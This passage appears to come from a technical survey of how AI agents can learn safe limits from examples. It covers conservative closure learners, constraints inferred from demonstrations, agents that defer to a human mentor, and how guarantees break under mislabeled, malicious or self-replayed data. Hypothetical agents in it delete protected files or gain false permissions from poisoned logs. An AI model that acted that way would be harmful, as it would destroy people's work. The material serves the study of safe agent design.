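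One application isn't always enough, as an adapted version of their example shows. The robot's pool of trips is spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 2 m/s, and the accepted trips are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. Each candidate rule sets either a minimum or a maximum speed, not both. The true rule could be a minimum of 0.5 m/s, with nobody requesting more than 1.5, or a maximum of 1.5 m/s, with nobody requesting less than 0.5. The data are identical in both cases, and a robot that picks the wrong rule errs on a third of requests.

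The remedy is to apply Pessimistic-ERM repeatedly. Each of the two rules permits all accepted trips and 75% of the pool, so the learner might choose the minimum of 0.5 in the first round. It then removes the pool trips below 0.5. The minimum permits all the remaining trips, while the maximum of 1.5 permits only two thirds of them, so the learner chooses the maximum in the second round. It ends by permitting only what every chosen rule permits, which is 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. This combined rule is correct on every request in both cases, although it isn't one of the candidate rules.

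In general the learner runs (σε)^(−q) rounds, where ε is the tolerated error. It needs on the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q)

positive examples and as many unlabeled ones, apart from logarithmic factors. With ε = 5% and σ = 1/2, the denominator contributes a factor of 1,600 for q = 1 and 2.56 million for q = 2, so the quality of the pool matters a great deal. Every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in this way, including the two bands of acceptable speeds that positive examples alone could never reveal. Lee and colleagues report that a 2026 paper gives an efficient algorithm for unions of speed bands like these. For many other classes, the running time of their own efficient version typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

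This guarantee covers total error, and the learner's error is no longer one-sided. If finished edits are rare, a pool of a few hundred files could easily contain none. Middle and Everything would then permit the same pool files, and nothing in Pessimistic-ERM favors Middle. A careful designer could break such ties in favor of the narrower rule. But if the pool leaves out a whole kind of violation, the smoothness condition assumes that the AI will never encounter it, and an agent that invents new acts can make that assumption false.

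### Routes that a demonstrator did not take

If a technician drives the delivery robot 40 meters around a wing when a corridor would have taken it to the same place in 25, the technician probably had a reason to avoid the corridor. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) base a method on this inference in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the demonstrator minimizes a known objective, such as distance, while obeying an unknown constraint. Any route that does better on that objective and satisfies all the known constraints must then break the unknown one, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Each demonstration thus provides many examples of violations without anyone having to commit one.

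Their program divides the map into cells and looks for a map of unsafe cells that meets two requirements:

- Every cell on a demonstrated route is safe.
- Every cheaper route contains at least one unsafe cell.

A more efficient route reveals less about which cells are unsafe when it crosses many unvisited cells. If it crosses ten, at least one must be unsafe, but it could be any of them. This eliminates only the maps in which all ten are safe, one in 1,024. If the route crosses only one unvisited cell, that cell must be unsafe, which eliminates half the maps. The program therefore keeps most of a demonstration fixed and looks for more efficient versions of short stretches.

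Chou and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. Here is how many remained:

| Demonstrations | Using demonstrated routes only | Also using cheaper routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

It remained unclear which of two cells was unsafe. More demonstrations could not have settled this, because no task had a more efficient route through just one of them.

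Such limits are common. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most half a meter per step, a learner can establish as unsafe only points within half a meter of the forbidden region's edge. Any route to the interior must cross this outer shell, and the shell alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the route. In a forbidden room of 10 by 10 meters, the shell covers 19% of the floor. To fill in the rest, they added a preference for maps in which neighboring cells have the same status, safe or unsafe. In one test this recovered a U-shaped region without error, but the preference is a guess, and they give no guarantee for it.

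Chou and colleagues call their estimate conservative because, under suitable conditions, it marks a cell as unsafe only if every remaining map does. But this makes it unsafe to rely on, because a robot that avoids only the cells proven unsafe will drive into undecided ones. In their tests, the proven region was often much smaller than the true unsafe region. A cautious robot should enter only cells that every remaining map marks as safe. If any set of cells could be unsafe, the only cells that meet this standard are those already visited in demonstrations, and the inferred violations don't add any.

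Avoided shortcuts are far more useful if the designers know that there is exactly one forbidden box. Accepted trips alone still can't show that an unvisited spot is safe, but once an avoided shortcut has revealed one forbidden spot, they can show that many others are. A new spot is safe if the smallest box around it and the forbidden spot also contains a place from an accepted trip, because a forbidden box that covered both spots would have to cover that place too.

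This inference fails if the technician didn't know about the corridor. When any set of cells could be unsafe, the mistake causes only a false prohibition. But when there is a single forbidden box, it can cause a false permission, because the robot concludes that the forbidden room is in the harmless corridor and treats the rest of the hospital as safe, including the real forbidden room.

If the designers know that a demonstration is at most 1 + δ times as long as the shortest safe route, they can be certain that a route is unsafe only if it is shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ. For a 40-meter demonstration with δ = 0.25, the limit is 32 meters. The 25-meter corridor still counts as unsafe, but a 35-meter shortcut could be safe or unsafe.

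Chou and colleagues used a softer version for people driving around a box and between trees in a simulator. They treated any path with less than 90% of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily to zero as the path's cost rose to match the driver's. A path at 95% of the driver's cost had a 50% chance of being unsafe. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some of the guessed labels were bound to be wrong.

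The method also depends on knowing what the demonstrator was minimizing. A technician who stays out of the corridor at night to avoid waking patients may be following a preference rather than a rule, but the robot would record a prohibition.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still use the assumption that demonstrations are optimal to make up for missing unsafe data. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* instead treats any departure from the expert's behavior as suspect, without inferring why the expert behaved that way. Its policy maximizes reward while a penalty keeps it within a distance δ of the expert's behavior, with δ = 0 for constraints that must hold strictly. This method doesn't require a known cost function that explains the demonstrations. However, the policy copies the expert's lapses about as often as they occurred, and even a small δ may allow a serious violation.

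### What people infer from a list of permissions

What a teacher leaves out can also be informative, because the teacher chose what to mention. If a farm closes two of its hundred barns to visitors, a sensible teacher will name those two, but if it opens only two, the teacher will name the open ones. A learner who hears only permissions can therefore guess that everything else is forbidden.

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) tested whether people reason like this. Their participants learned the rules of an imaginary community of mice. Some learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others learned that mice may not enter either. All then judged whether a mouse may enter the green barn, which the rules didn't mention. Those who had learned permissions tended to infer that entering it was forbidden, while those who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that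 entering it was allowed. Gaus and Nichols describe the same pattern in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults, 40 in each group. They also asked another 40 adults who had learned that mice must visit both barns. The average ratings of a visit to the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6, were:

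| Rules learned | "Permissible" | "Forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Young children differ somewhat. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a follow-up with 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, found that children who had learned prohibitions were still reluctant to allow anything new until age five.

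For an AI, the adults' reading of permissions is the safe one, because treating everything unmentioned as forbidden can only cause false prohibitions. But that reading depends on the list being deliberate. Stegall and colleagues told their participants that the rule book had only two rules. A technician who deletes a temporary file isn't giving a complete list of permissions, so the deletion is weaker evidence that deleting drafts is forbidden than a written permission would be.

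Instructions that mix permissions with prohibitions can mislead readers. Nichols and Gaus found that people who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to infer that anything unmentioned was allowed, although less so if the act might be harmful. A studio that writes only "you may delete temporary files" has probably implied that drafts are off limits. If it adds "never delete a finished edit" as a precaution, a reader may conclude that deleting drafts is allowed. The studio can avoid this by stating the default. These experiments tested people, and an AI system might read the same instructions differently.

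### The case for prohibitions

The methods above all try to recover violations from acceptable behavior. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that alignment should start from the violations themselves. People's preferences depend on who is asking, what they already know and what they want the answer for, and these factors interact. Cheng believes no finite set of examples can capture this, so a model trained on preferences learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. Rejections are simpler, because an answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a false statement is false whoever asks. Each prohibition only removes possible behaviors, and Cheng argues that after enough of them, whatever remains is approximately acceptable.

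Cheng reports no new experiments but cites several results from language models. In one, a method that penalized wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning matched standard training methods on mathematics tests. Other methods trained models with rejected answers alone. Cheng doesn't extend the claim to helpfulness, creativity or tone, which may be hard to write as prohibitions.

The earlier results on certification support Cheng on one point, since labeled violations can rule out permissive rules that acceptable examples can't.

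The weak step is Cheng's claim that prohibitions "can, in principle, be exhaustively enumerated". Yudkowsky's burritos are a counterexample, because iodine-131 is still allowed after the user has prohibited botulinum and ricin. The set of permitted acts can keep shrinking without ever becoming safe. If a disk receives new finished edits every day and each prohibition protects one of them, the agent's options narrow forever while infinitely many violations remain. Cheng appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim but no number of confirmations can prove it. "This list contains every violation" is also a universal claim, so Popper's point counts against ever knowing that the list is complete.

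Some prohibitions depend on context too. Cheng's examples of violations include revealing private information, but a doctor who sends a patient's records to a specialist does nothing wrong. Violations also are not always independent of one another. Deleting one of two copies of a finished edit may be harmless, but deleting both destroys the edit.

The training results answer this question less fully than they seem to. Cheng attributes them to the model's earlier training on ordinary text, which already makes good answers likely, so suppressing bad answers leaves mostly good ones. The results therefore still depend heavily on acceptable examples. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are violations and prohibitions remove 99.9% of these. If the model otherwise answers as before, about one answer in 9,000 is still a violation. But an AI that searches for the highest-scoring act could choose a remaining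 violation every time if that violation scores highest.

Prohibitions are safer as exceptions to a list of permissions than as a replacement for one. With both, the agent refuses dangerous actions that nobody thought of, unless the permissions happen to cover them, and the prohibitions can correct permissions that are too broad. For instance, the delivery robot's box let it carry 9 kg at 1.1 m/s, which exceeded the true limit on speed times load. Prohibiting trips above that limit would remove the dangerous corner of the box without anyone having to list the other ways a trip can go wrong.

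## What changes if the AI can ask a person before acting?

Suppose the disk agent has seen the technician delete one temporary file. Its closure is temporary files and logs, so on its own it would always refuse to delete drafts. If it can ask for help, it hands the decision about a draft to the technician, who deletes it. This frees disk space for the studio and gives the agent a positive example that rules out Narrow. From then on, the agent deletes drafts without asking.

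For box rules we can count the questions. Suppose the delivery robot asks whenever a requested trip lies outside its closure, and a staff member then drives it. Suppose also that all requested trips are acceptable and are independent draws from one distribution. The trips that the robot makes alone lie inside the closure and wouldn't have changed it, so the closure is the same as if the staff had shown the robot every trip so far. By the earlier bound on refusals, trip number k needs a question with a probability of at most v/k, where v is the VC dimension. Over T trips, the expected number of questions is therefore at most

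v(1 + ln(T/v)).

With two features, speed and load, v is 4, so the robot asks at most 54 questions in a million trips. With 20 features, it asks at most 445. If the box assumption holds, the robot still never permits an unacceptable trip.

The agent learns nothing from some questions. When asked about a draft, the technician may delete a temporary file instead, and the agent still won't know whether drafts may be deleted. If the staff decline to make an unacceptable trip, the closure doesn't grow, so the robot will ask again next time. The robot can avoid some of these repeat questions by remembering which trips the staff declined. If the smallest box around the accepted trips and the new one contains a declined trip, the new trip must be a violation too.

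### Traps

Asking matters most when a mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying them, so whatever it does, it fails in one of the two possible worlds.

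Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a dead end a trap and lets the agent delegate any decision to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes an action that is best in the long term with probability greater than ε. A technician who picks at random among the safe deletions is sane if ε is small enough.

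The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each act, it checks whether the advisor might take that act under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. This is close to the closure rule, with "the advisor might do this" in place of "this is permitted". The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If all hypotheses start equally likely, the chance that it ever discards the true one is at most ηN.

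Since the advisor sometimes takes the best act, the agent can learn which act that is and take it every time, and so do much better than the advisor. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows tenfold, and the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. Both bounds grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make them about 1,000 times larger. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and acts. An earlier version needed an advisor who was more likely to choose the best act than any other, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

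Even the weaker assumption requires that the technician never make a mistake. Suppose the technician accidentally deletes a finished edit once in a million times. The agent checks only whether the technician's chance of doing this is above zero, so it would be free to delete finished edits as often as its plan requires.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses and make weaker assumptions about the person, whom they call a mentor. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards depend on what the agent does. At each step it does the following:

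1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight, meaning how probable they are given everything so far.
2. It keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of the total weight.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case among the models it kept.
4. It samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst case by more than a random positive margin, it defers to the mentor. It also defers if its own worst case is zero.

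Here is a small example for the disk agent, with values between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Weight | Value of deleting drafts | Value of deleting temporary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the drafts | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Somebody needs the drafts | 7% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Somebody needs every file | 3% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximized average value would delete drafts, which are worth 0.81 on average, rather than temporary files, which are worth 0.58. With β = 95%, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and plans to delete temporary files, because their worst case is 0.6 and the worst case for drafts is 0. It may still ask the technician first. Suppose it is sure that the technician would delete drafts, and it draws its margin uniformly from 0 to 2. It samples the first world-model 90% of the time. In that world the technician's plan is better by 0.3, and the margin is smaller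 than that 15% of the time, so the agent asks 13.5% of the time. With β = 98%, it keeps all three models and every plan has a worst case of 0, so it always asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

- With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the long run at least approaches the mentor's.
- With probability 1, the chance that the agent asks falls toward zero.
- For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

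In the last formula, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model μ. The constant c_E comes from the proof, which introduces a second world-model, μ_E, that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the weight of μ_E relative to μ stays fixed at c_E. Acceptable examples couldn't refute an overly permissive rule for much the same reason, but here the model that can't be refuted makes the agent careful. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps μ_E among its models. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

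The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which is what the poisoned burrito example required. They can make the probability of safety as close to 1 as they like by raising β, but they may need an extreme value. If w(μ) and c_E are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make the first N decisions could raise the weight of the true model considerably.

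The results assume that the true world-model is in the agent's set, that the mentor's policy is in another countable set, and that every reward the agent receives is above some positive minimum. They also assume that a program can detect E within the computing limits the designers place on world-models, because otherwise the agent's set might not contain μ_E. The results on value and asking hold only in the long run, after an unspecified number of steps. Computing the agent's decisions is infeasible unless the set of world-models is very simple.

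The agent is as cautious about harmless new actions as about disastrous ones. If nobody has ever compressed a file on the studio's disk, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably wait for the technician to do it first. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

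### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops rewards. Its learner considers a countable set of models of the demonstrator and keeps the most probable ones. It performs each act with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that act, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose the disk agent keeps two models of the technician. In one, the technician deletes a temporary file 70% of the time and a log 30% of the time. In the other, the technician deletes a temporary file 50% of the time, a log 20% and a draft 30%. The agent deletes a temporary file 50% of the time and a log 20% of the time, never deletes a draft on its own, and asks the remaining 30% of the time.

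If the agent keeps the true model among its candidates, it never takes an act on its own with a higher probability than the technician would. If the technician makes a slip once in a million times, the agent therefore makes it no more often than that at each of its own decisions, unlike in Kosoy's method. This approach also differs from training a system to maximize reward while staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted person, which *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) found unreliable.

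Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency whose employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Most steps required no recommendation, and the questions covered about 4% of those that did.

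The theory is much weaker than this result. A parameter α determines how many models the imitator keeps, and a smaller α means more models and more questions. The probability that it ever drops the true model is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. In the test α was 10^−14, so if all models started out equally likely, this probability was at most about five in a billion. To limit the questions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking is at most

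(number of acts) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

For the travel agency, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length even if the imitator asks at every step, so the bound gives no information about the test.

Their bound on whole sequences of events has a similar weakness. It shows that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. However, with only two acts, α = 0.1, w = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10^−2,100. The imitator may do far better in practice, as it did in the test. Cohen and colleagues name the choice of α and the need for a true model in the set as the main weaknesses of their method.

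### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

These three methods reason from explicit hypotheses about the world or the person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies instead on similarity between situations. The payoff of an act is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet, and the agent tries to maximize the product of all its payoffs. Small risks accumulate in this product, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

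The agent never sees its payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If π(x) is the mentor's act in situation x and μ(x, y) is the payoff of act y there, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L. If the staff drive at 1.0 m/s with a load of 4.0 kg, the same speed should be almost as safe as their own choice with 4.1 kg.

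This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps in which it asks shrinks toward zero, even when the mentor never would cause one. Suppose situations are spread evenly over a line divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin flip decides which of two acts is right in each section. With L = 1, a wrong act adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

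The mentor's policy must therefore also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations satisfy a smoothness condition like that of Lee and colleagues, or the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

The algorithm combines two safeguards. The first limits how often the agent is wrong by using a standard learning method to predict the mentor's act and occasional random questions to correct the predictions. The second limits the added risk from each mistake to L × r, because the agent also asks whenever its situation is farther than a distance r from every situation in which it previously asked and the mentor chose the act it is about to take. If the agent differs from the mentor 100 times and each mistake adds a risk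 of at most one in 100,000, the total added risk is at most 0.1%.

In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also pursue rewards in a world with irreversible changes. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same starting point. Many earlier analyses evaluated an agent only on the situations it reached, so an agent that had landed in Hell could score perfectly because nothing it did there made any difference. The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs, which means the agent's safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions, including ones that measure the chance of ending up in a given group of states. An agent that matches the mentor on all of these must reach similar states, and so earn similar rewards.

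The share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps give:

| Features | Share of questions, 2024 rate | Share of questions, 2025 rate | Increase in run length that halves the 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
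| 2 | 25% | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 4.2 million times |
| 20 | 84% | 72% | 4.4 trillion times |

Plaut and colleagues call their 2025 rates "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The robot that assumed a box needed at most 445 questions for 20 features because one accepted trip at the edge of the box opened up a large region, whereas an accepted trip here covers only its immediate surroundings. Plaut and colleagues expect that collecting demonstrations beforehand would considerably reduce the number of questions. They also note that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which is comparable to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that.

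The four approaches ask for different things:

| Method | What the designers must supply | What the person must be like | How well the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best act | Close to the best possible |
| Cohen and Hutter | A countable set of world-models that includes the truth | Has a policy in a countable set, and avoids the disasters in question | At least as well as the mentor in the long run |
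| Cohen and colleagues | A countable set of demonstrator models that includes the truth | Acts safely, if the imitator is to be safe | Much like the demonstrator |
| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable class of policies and a measure of similarity | Follows a fixed policy that is almost always safe | Nearly as well as the mentor |

### When the person is slow, confused or less capable

In all four models the person responds within the same step. The disk agent can approximate this by leaving the disk alone until the technician returns, but a car on a motorway cannot wait. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add that giving every deployed AI system a human supervisor may be impractical. They study an agent that can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining is always safe but teaches it nothing, so it has to learn by acting.

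Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only in situations fairly close to those where its policy works well, and stops where the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average loss per step approaches zero when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But it learns from acts that do limited harm, so it doesn't avoid violations altogether. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average loss approaches zero if every situation is very unfamiliar. In that case, an agent with nobody to ask can stay safe only by abstaining every time.

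A mentor may also fail to understand the situation. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may not recognize a series of acts as dangerous, yet could be trusted never to carry it out because it is too complicated. This favors asking "what would you do?" over "may I do this?". But the first question is also hard to answer if the agent has changed the surroundings. Suppose the agent has spent months reorganizing the studio's folders, and the technician, asked to take over, mistakes a finished edit for a temporary file and deletes it. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee excludes events the mentor causes, so it still holds even though the edit is gone. The deletion also sets a precedent, so the guarantee no longer covers further deletions of the same kind. Kosoy's method rules out such mistakes by assuming that the advisor is sane in every state, including states people would never have reached without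 the AI.

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, an agent with no regret may do so as well. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

Some mentors are safe only because they are less capable than the agent. A technician may never have destroyed the studio's archive because that would take a long series of commands, each ordinary on its own, that the technician couldn't have devised. Cohen and Hutter's agent is protected against such a series in principle, since destroying the archive would be unprecedented. But the protection is weaker for events that take longer to describe. If each extra bit in a world-model's description halves its prior weight, an event that takes 30 more bits to describe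 requires 1 − β to be about a billion times smaller for the same guarantee. The agent is therefore least protected against intricate disasters, which a less capable mentor is also least likely to foresee. The imitator is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't search for its own plans, but for the same reason it can't be expected to do better than the technician.

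## When do the guarantees fail?

Suppose the hospital's log wrongly records a trip at 1.9 m/s with 3 kg as accepted, when the true speed limit is 1.5 m/s. From the five genuine trips, the delivery robot had learned a box of 0.4–1.1 m/s and 2–9 kg. The box now stretches to 1.9 m/s, and its area grows from 4.9 to 10.5. The robot is allowed to carry 9 kg at 1.9 m/s, although no example included a heavy load at that speed. The bad example causes false permissions, because every trip above 1.5 m/s is a violation.

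According to Ben-David and colleagues, the closure is safe because the true rule contains every example. A single recorded violation removes the true rule from the version space, and no later example can restore it. The violation also always enlarges the closure, because the closure of genuine examples lies inside the true permitted set and the violation lies outside that set. If one log entry in 1,000 is wrong, a log of 1,000 entries has a 63% chance of containing an error, and a log of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. More data therefore improves coverage but also makes the guarantee more likely to be void.

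### What tolerance costs

The learner can be designed to tolerate a few bad examples. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, use a "noisy closure" to do this. The learner keeps every rule that permits all but at most i of the examples, and it permits only what all of these rules permit. If at most i examples are bad, the true rule is among those kept, so the learner's only errors are again false prohibitions.

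For box rules, the learner discards the i most extreme values on each side. With i = 1, the robot's six recorded trips give a box of 0.7–1.1 m/s and 3–6 kg. The bad trip no longer does any harm, but the box's area is only 1.2, about a quarter of the area from the five genuine trips. The robot also won't repeat its 9 kg trip, since that could have been the mistake.

The cost grows with the number of features. If the acceptable trips are spread evenly over the true box and the features vary independently, 100 examples that are all genuine give this coverage on average:

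| Bad examples tolerated | 2 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 45% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% |

Coverage eventually stops improving with more examples if the bad ones remain a fixed share of the total, though more examples do help if the number of bad ones stays fixed. A learner that allows for 5% bad examples ignores about 5% of the range on each side of each feature, so with 20 features its coverage never gets much above 12%.

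For some classes of rules, the guarantees fail if even one example may be wrong. Li and Zhang prove this with a class that can be pictured as infinitely many folders, where each rule permits deleting everything in some of them. If the examples are reliable, one deletion from folder 7 shows that everything in that folder may be deleted. If one example may be wrong, the agent could see a thousand deletions, each from a different folder, and still not be certain that it may delete any particular new file.

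Li and Zhang show that a class that tolerates one bad example, meaning that some fixed number of examples is still enough to learn it, also tolerates any fixed number of bad examples. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows quickly. If a learner needs 10 examples when one may be bad, it needs at most 100 when two may be bad and at most 10,000 when three may be.

Learners that also see labeled violations have limits too. Under "malicious" noise, an adversary replaces a share of the data with anything it likes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents the classical result that no learner can then guarantee an error of ε if that share is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Suppose two rules disagree only about logs, which make up 5% of cases. An adversary that controls 4.8% of the data can add as many false labels for logs as there are true ones. The learner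 can't tell which rule is right, so it may be wrong about every log.

If the learner flips a coin to decide whether to delete each log, it will be wrong about only half of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) uses roughly this approach to reduce the achievable error to about half of η/(1 − η), where η is the share of malicious data. For η = 10%, that is 5.6%. But this is total error, and deciding deletions by coin flip is a poor safety measure.

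### Endless streams with bad examples

An agent that learns forever may receive infinitely many bad examples. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for generation, where the learner must eventually propose only new acceptable acts. It proves that generation remains possible for every countable list of rules if the share of bad examples shrinks toward zero, even if infinitely many acceptable acts never appear as examples. The missing acts matter less because false permissions count far more than false prohibitions in generation.

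The learner can no longer discard a rule for conflicting with one example, so it gives each rule a priority instead. It lowers a rule's priority each time too large a share of the examples falls outside that rule. The true rule fails this check only finitely many times, while rules that really conflict with the stream keep failing and continue to lose priority.

If the share of bad examples stays constant, some finite lists of rules become impossible to learn. Suppose the studio has ten endless folders, one of them protected, and the recorded deletions rotate through all ten. One example in ten is then bad, whichever folder is protected. An agent that keeps proposing deletions must return to some folder infinitely often, and that folder could be the protected one. With nine folders, the same rotation would make about 11% of the examples bad, which a 10% limit would rule out. In general, a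 list of fewer than 1/c rules can still be learned when a share c of the examples is bad.

Coverage suffers much sooner than validity. Mehrotra and colleagues show that some classes can't be generated with any positive density once there are infinitely many bad examples, even if these become ever rarer. For a learner that must state everything it would permit, even finitely many bad examples can be too many. Suppose the studio permits deleting either all files or only prime-numbered ones. When a few non-primes appear in the log, they may be mistakes, so to be safe the agent has to limit itself to the primes. If non-primes keep appearing, deleting any file was permitted all along, but the agent has infinitely often limited itself to the primes, which are a vanishing share of the files.

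The results improve if easy examples come before hard ones. Suppose the nth example, when genuine, is always among the first 2n acceptable acts in some standard order. Then the learner can produce nearly a quarter of the acceptable acts, provided the share of bad examples tends to zero. Allowing the learner to make mistakes doesn't always help. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a class in which a learner can stop making errors but produce only a vanishing share of the acceptable acts, and allowing errors, however frequent, doesn't raise that share.

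Some bad examples may come from the agent itself. If the disk agent deletes a finished edit and the deletion later appears in the log as normal work, the agent learns from its own mistake. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this problem by letting an adversary feed the learner's past outputs back to it. If a fixed number of examples was enough without replay, the same number is enough with it. If the number was allowed to depend on the true rule, the guarantee can fail for some countable classes. Generation in the limit is still possible for all countable classes, but a learner that must name a rule from the class can fail even when the class is finite.

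Ignoring every example that matches an earlier output can fail as a defense. Racca and colleagues point out that the stream could then consist of one genuine example followed only by the learner's own outputs, leaving it with no new information. Their solution restricts what the learner may output early on. A closure learner with genuine examples does not have this problem, because everything it does already lies inside every surviving rule, so feeding its acts back rules none of them out.

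### Missing rules

False permissions can also arise when every example is correct. Suppose the studio accepts deleting temporary files and drafts but needs to keep its logs. The disk agent's three candidate rules all permit deleting logs, so after the first example of a deleted temporary file, its closure includes deleting logs.

Realizability is stricter than safety requires. The closure lies inside every surviving rule, so it is enough for one surviving rule to lie inside the true permitted set. Adding the candidate "temporary files only" would keep the agent from deleting logs at first. But once the technician deletes a draft, that candidate is refuted and the agent is again free to delete logs. The designers need a safe candidate that survives every example the agent might see, and only the true rule is certain to do so.

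A class can also be too small in a harmless way. If every candidate forbids a particular act that people accept, the learner refuses that act until an example of it rules out every candidate. This at least shows the designers that something is wrong. With boxes, they never get this warning, because every set of trips fits inside some box.

### Missing features

Suppose the hospital's staff drive at up to 1.1 m/s on dry floors and up to 0.5 m/s on wet ones, but the robot records only speed and load. Its closure then permits 1.1 m/s everywhere, which is a false permission on wet floors. The examples are all correct, and more of them wouldn't fix the error, because the closure can't set limits based on a feature missing from its rules.

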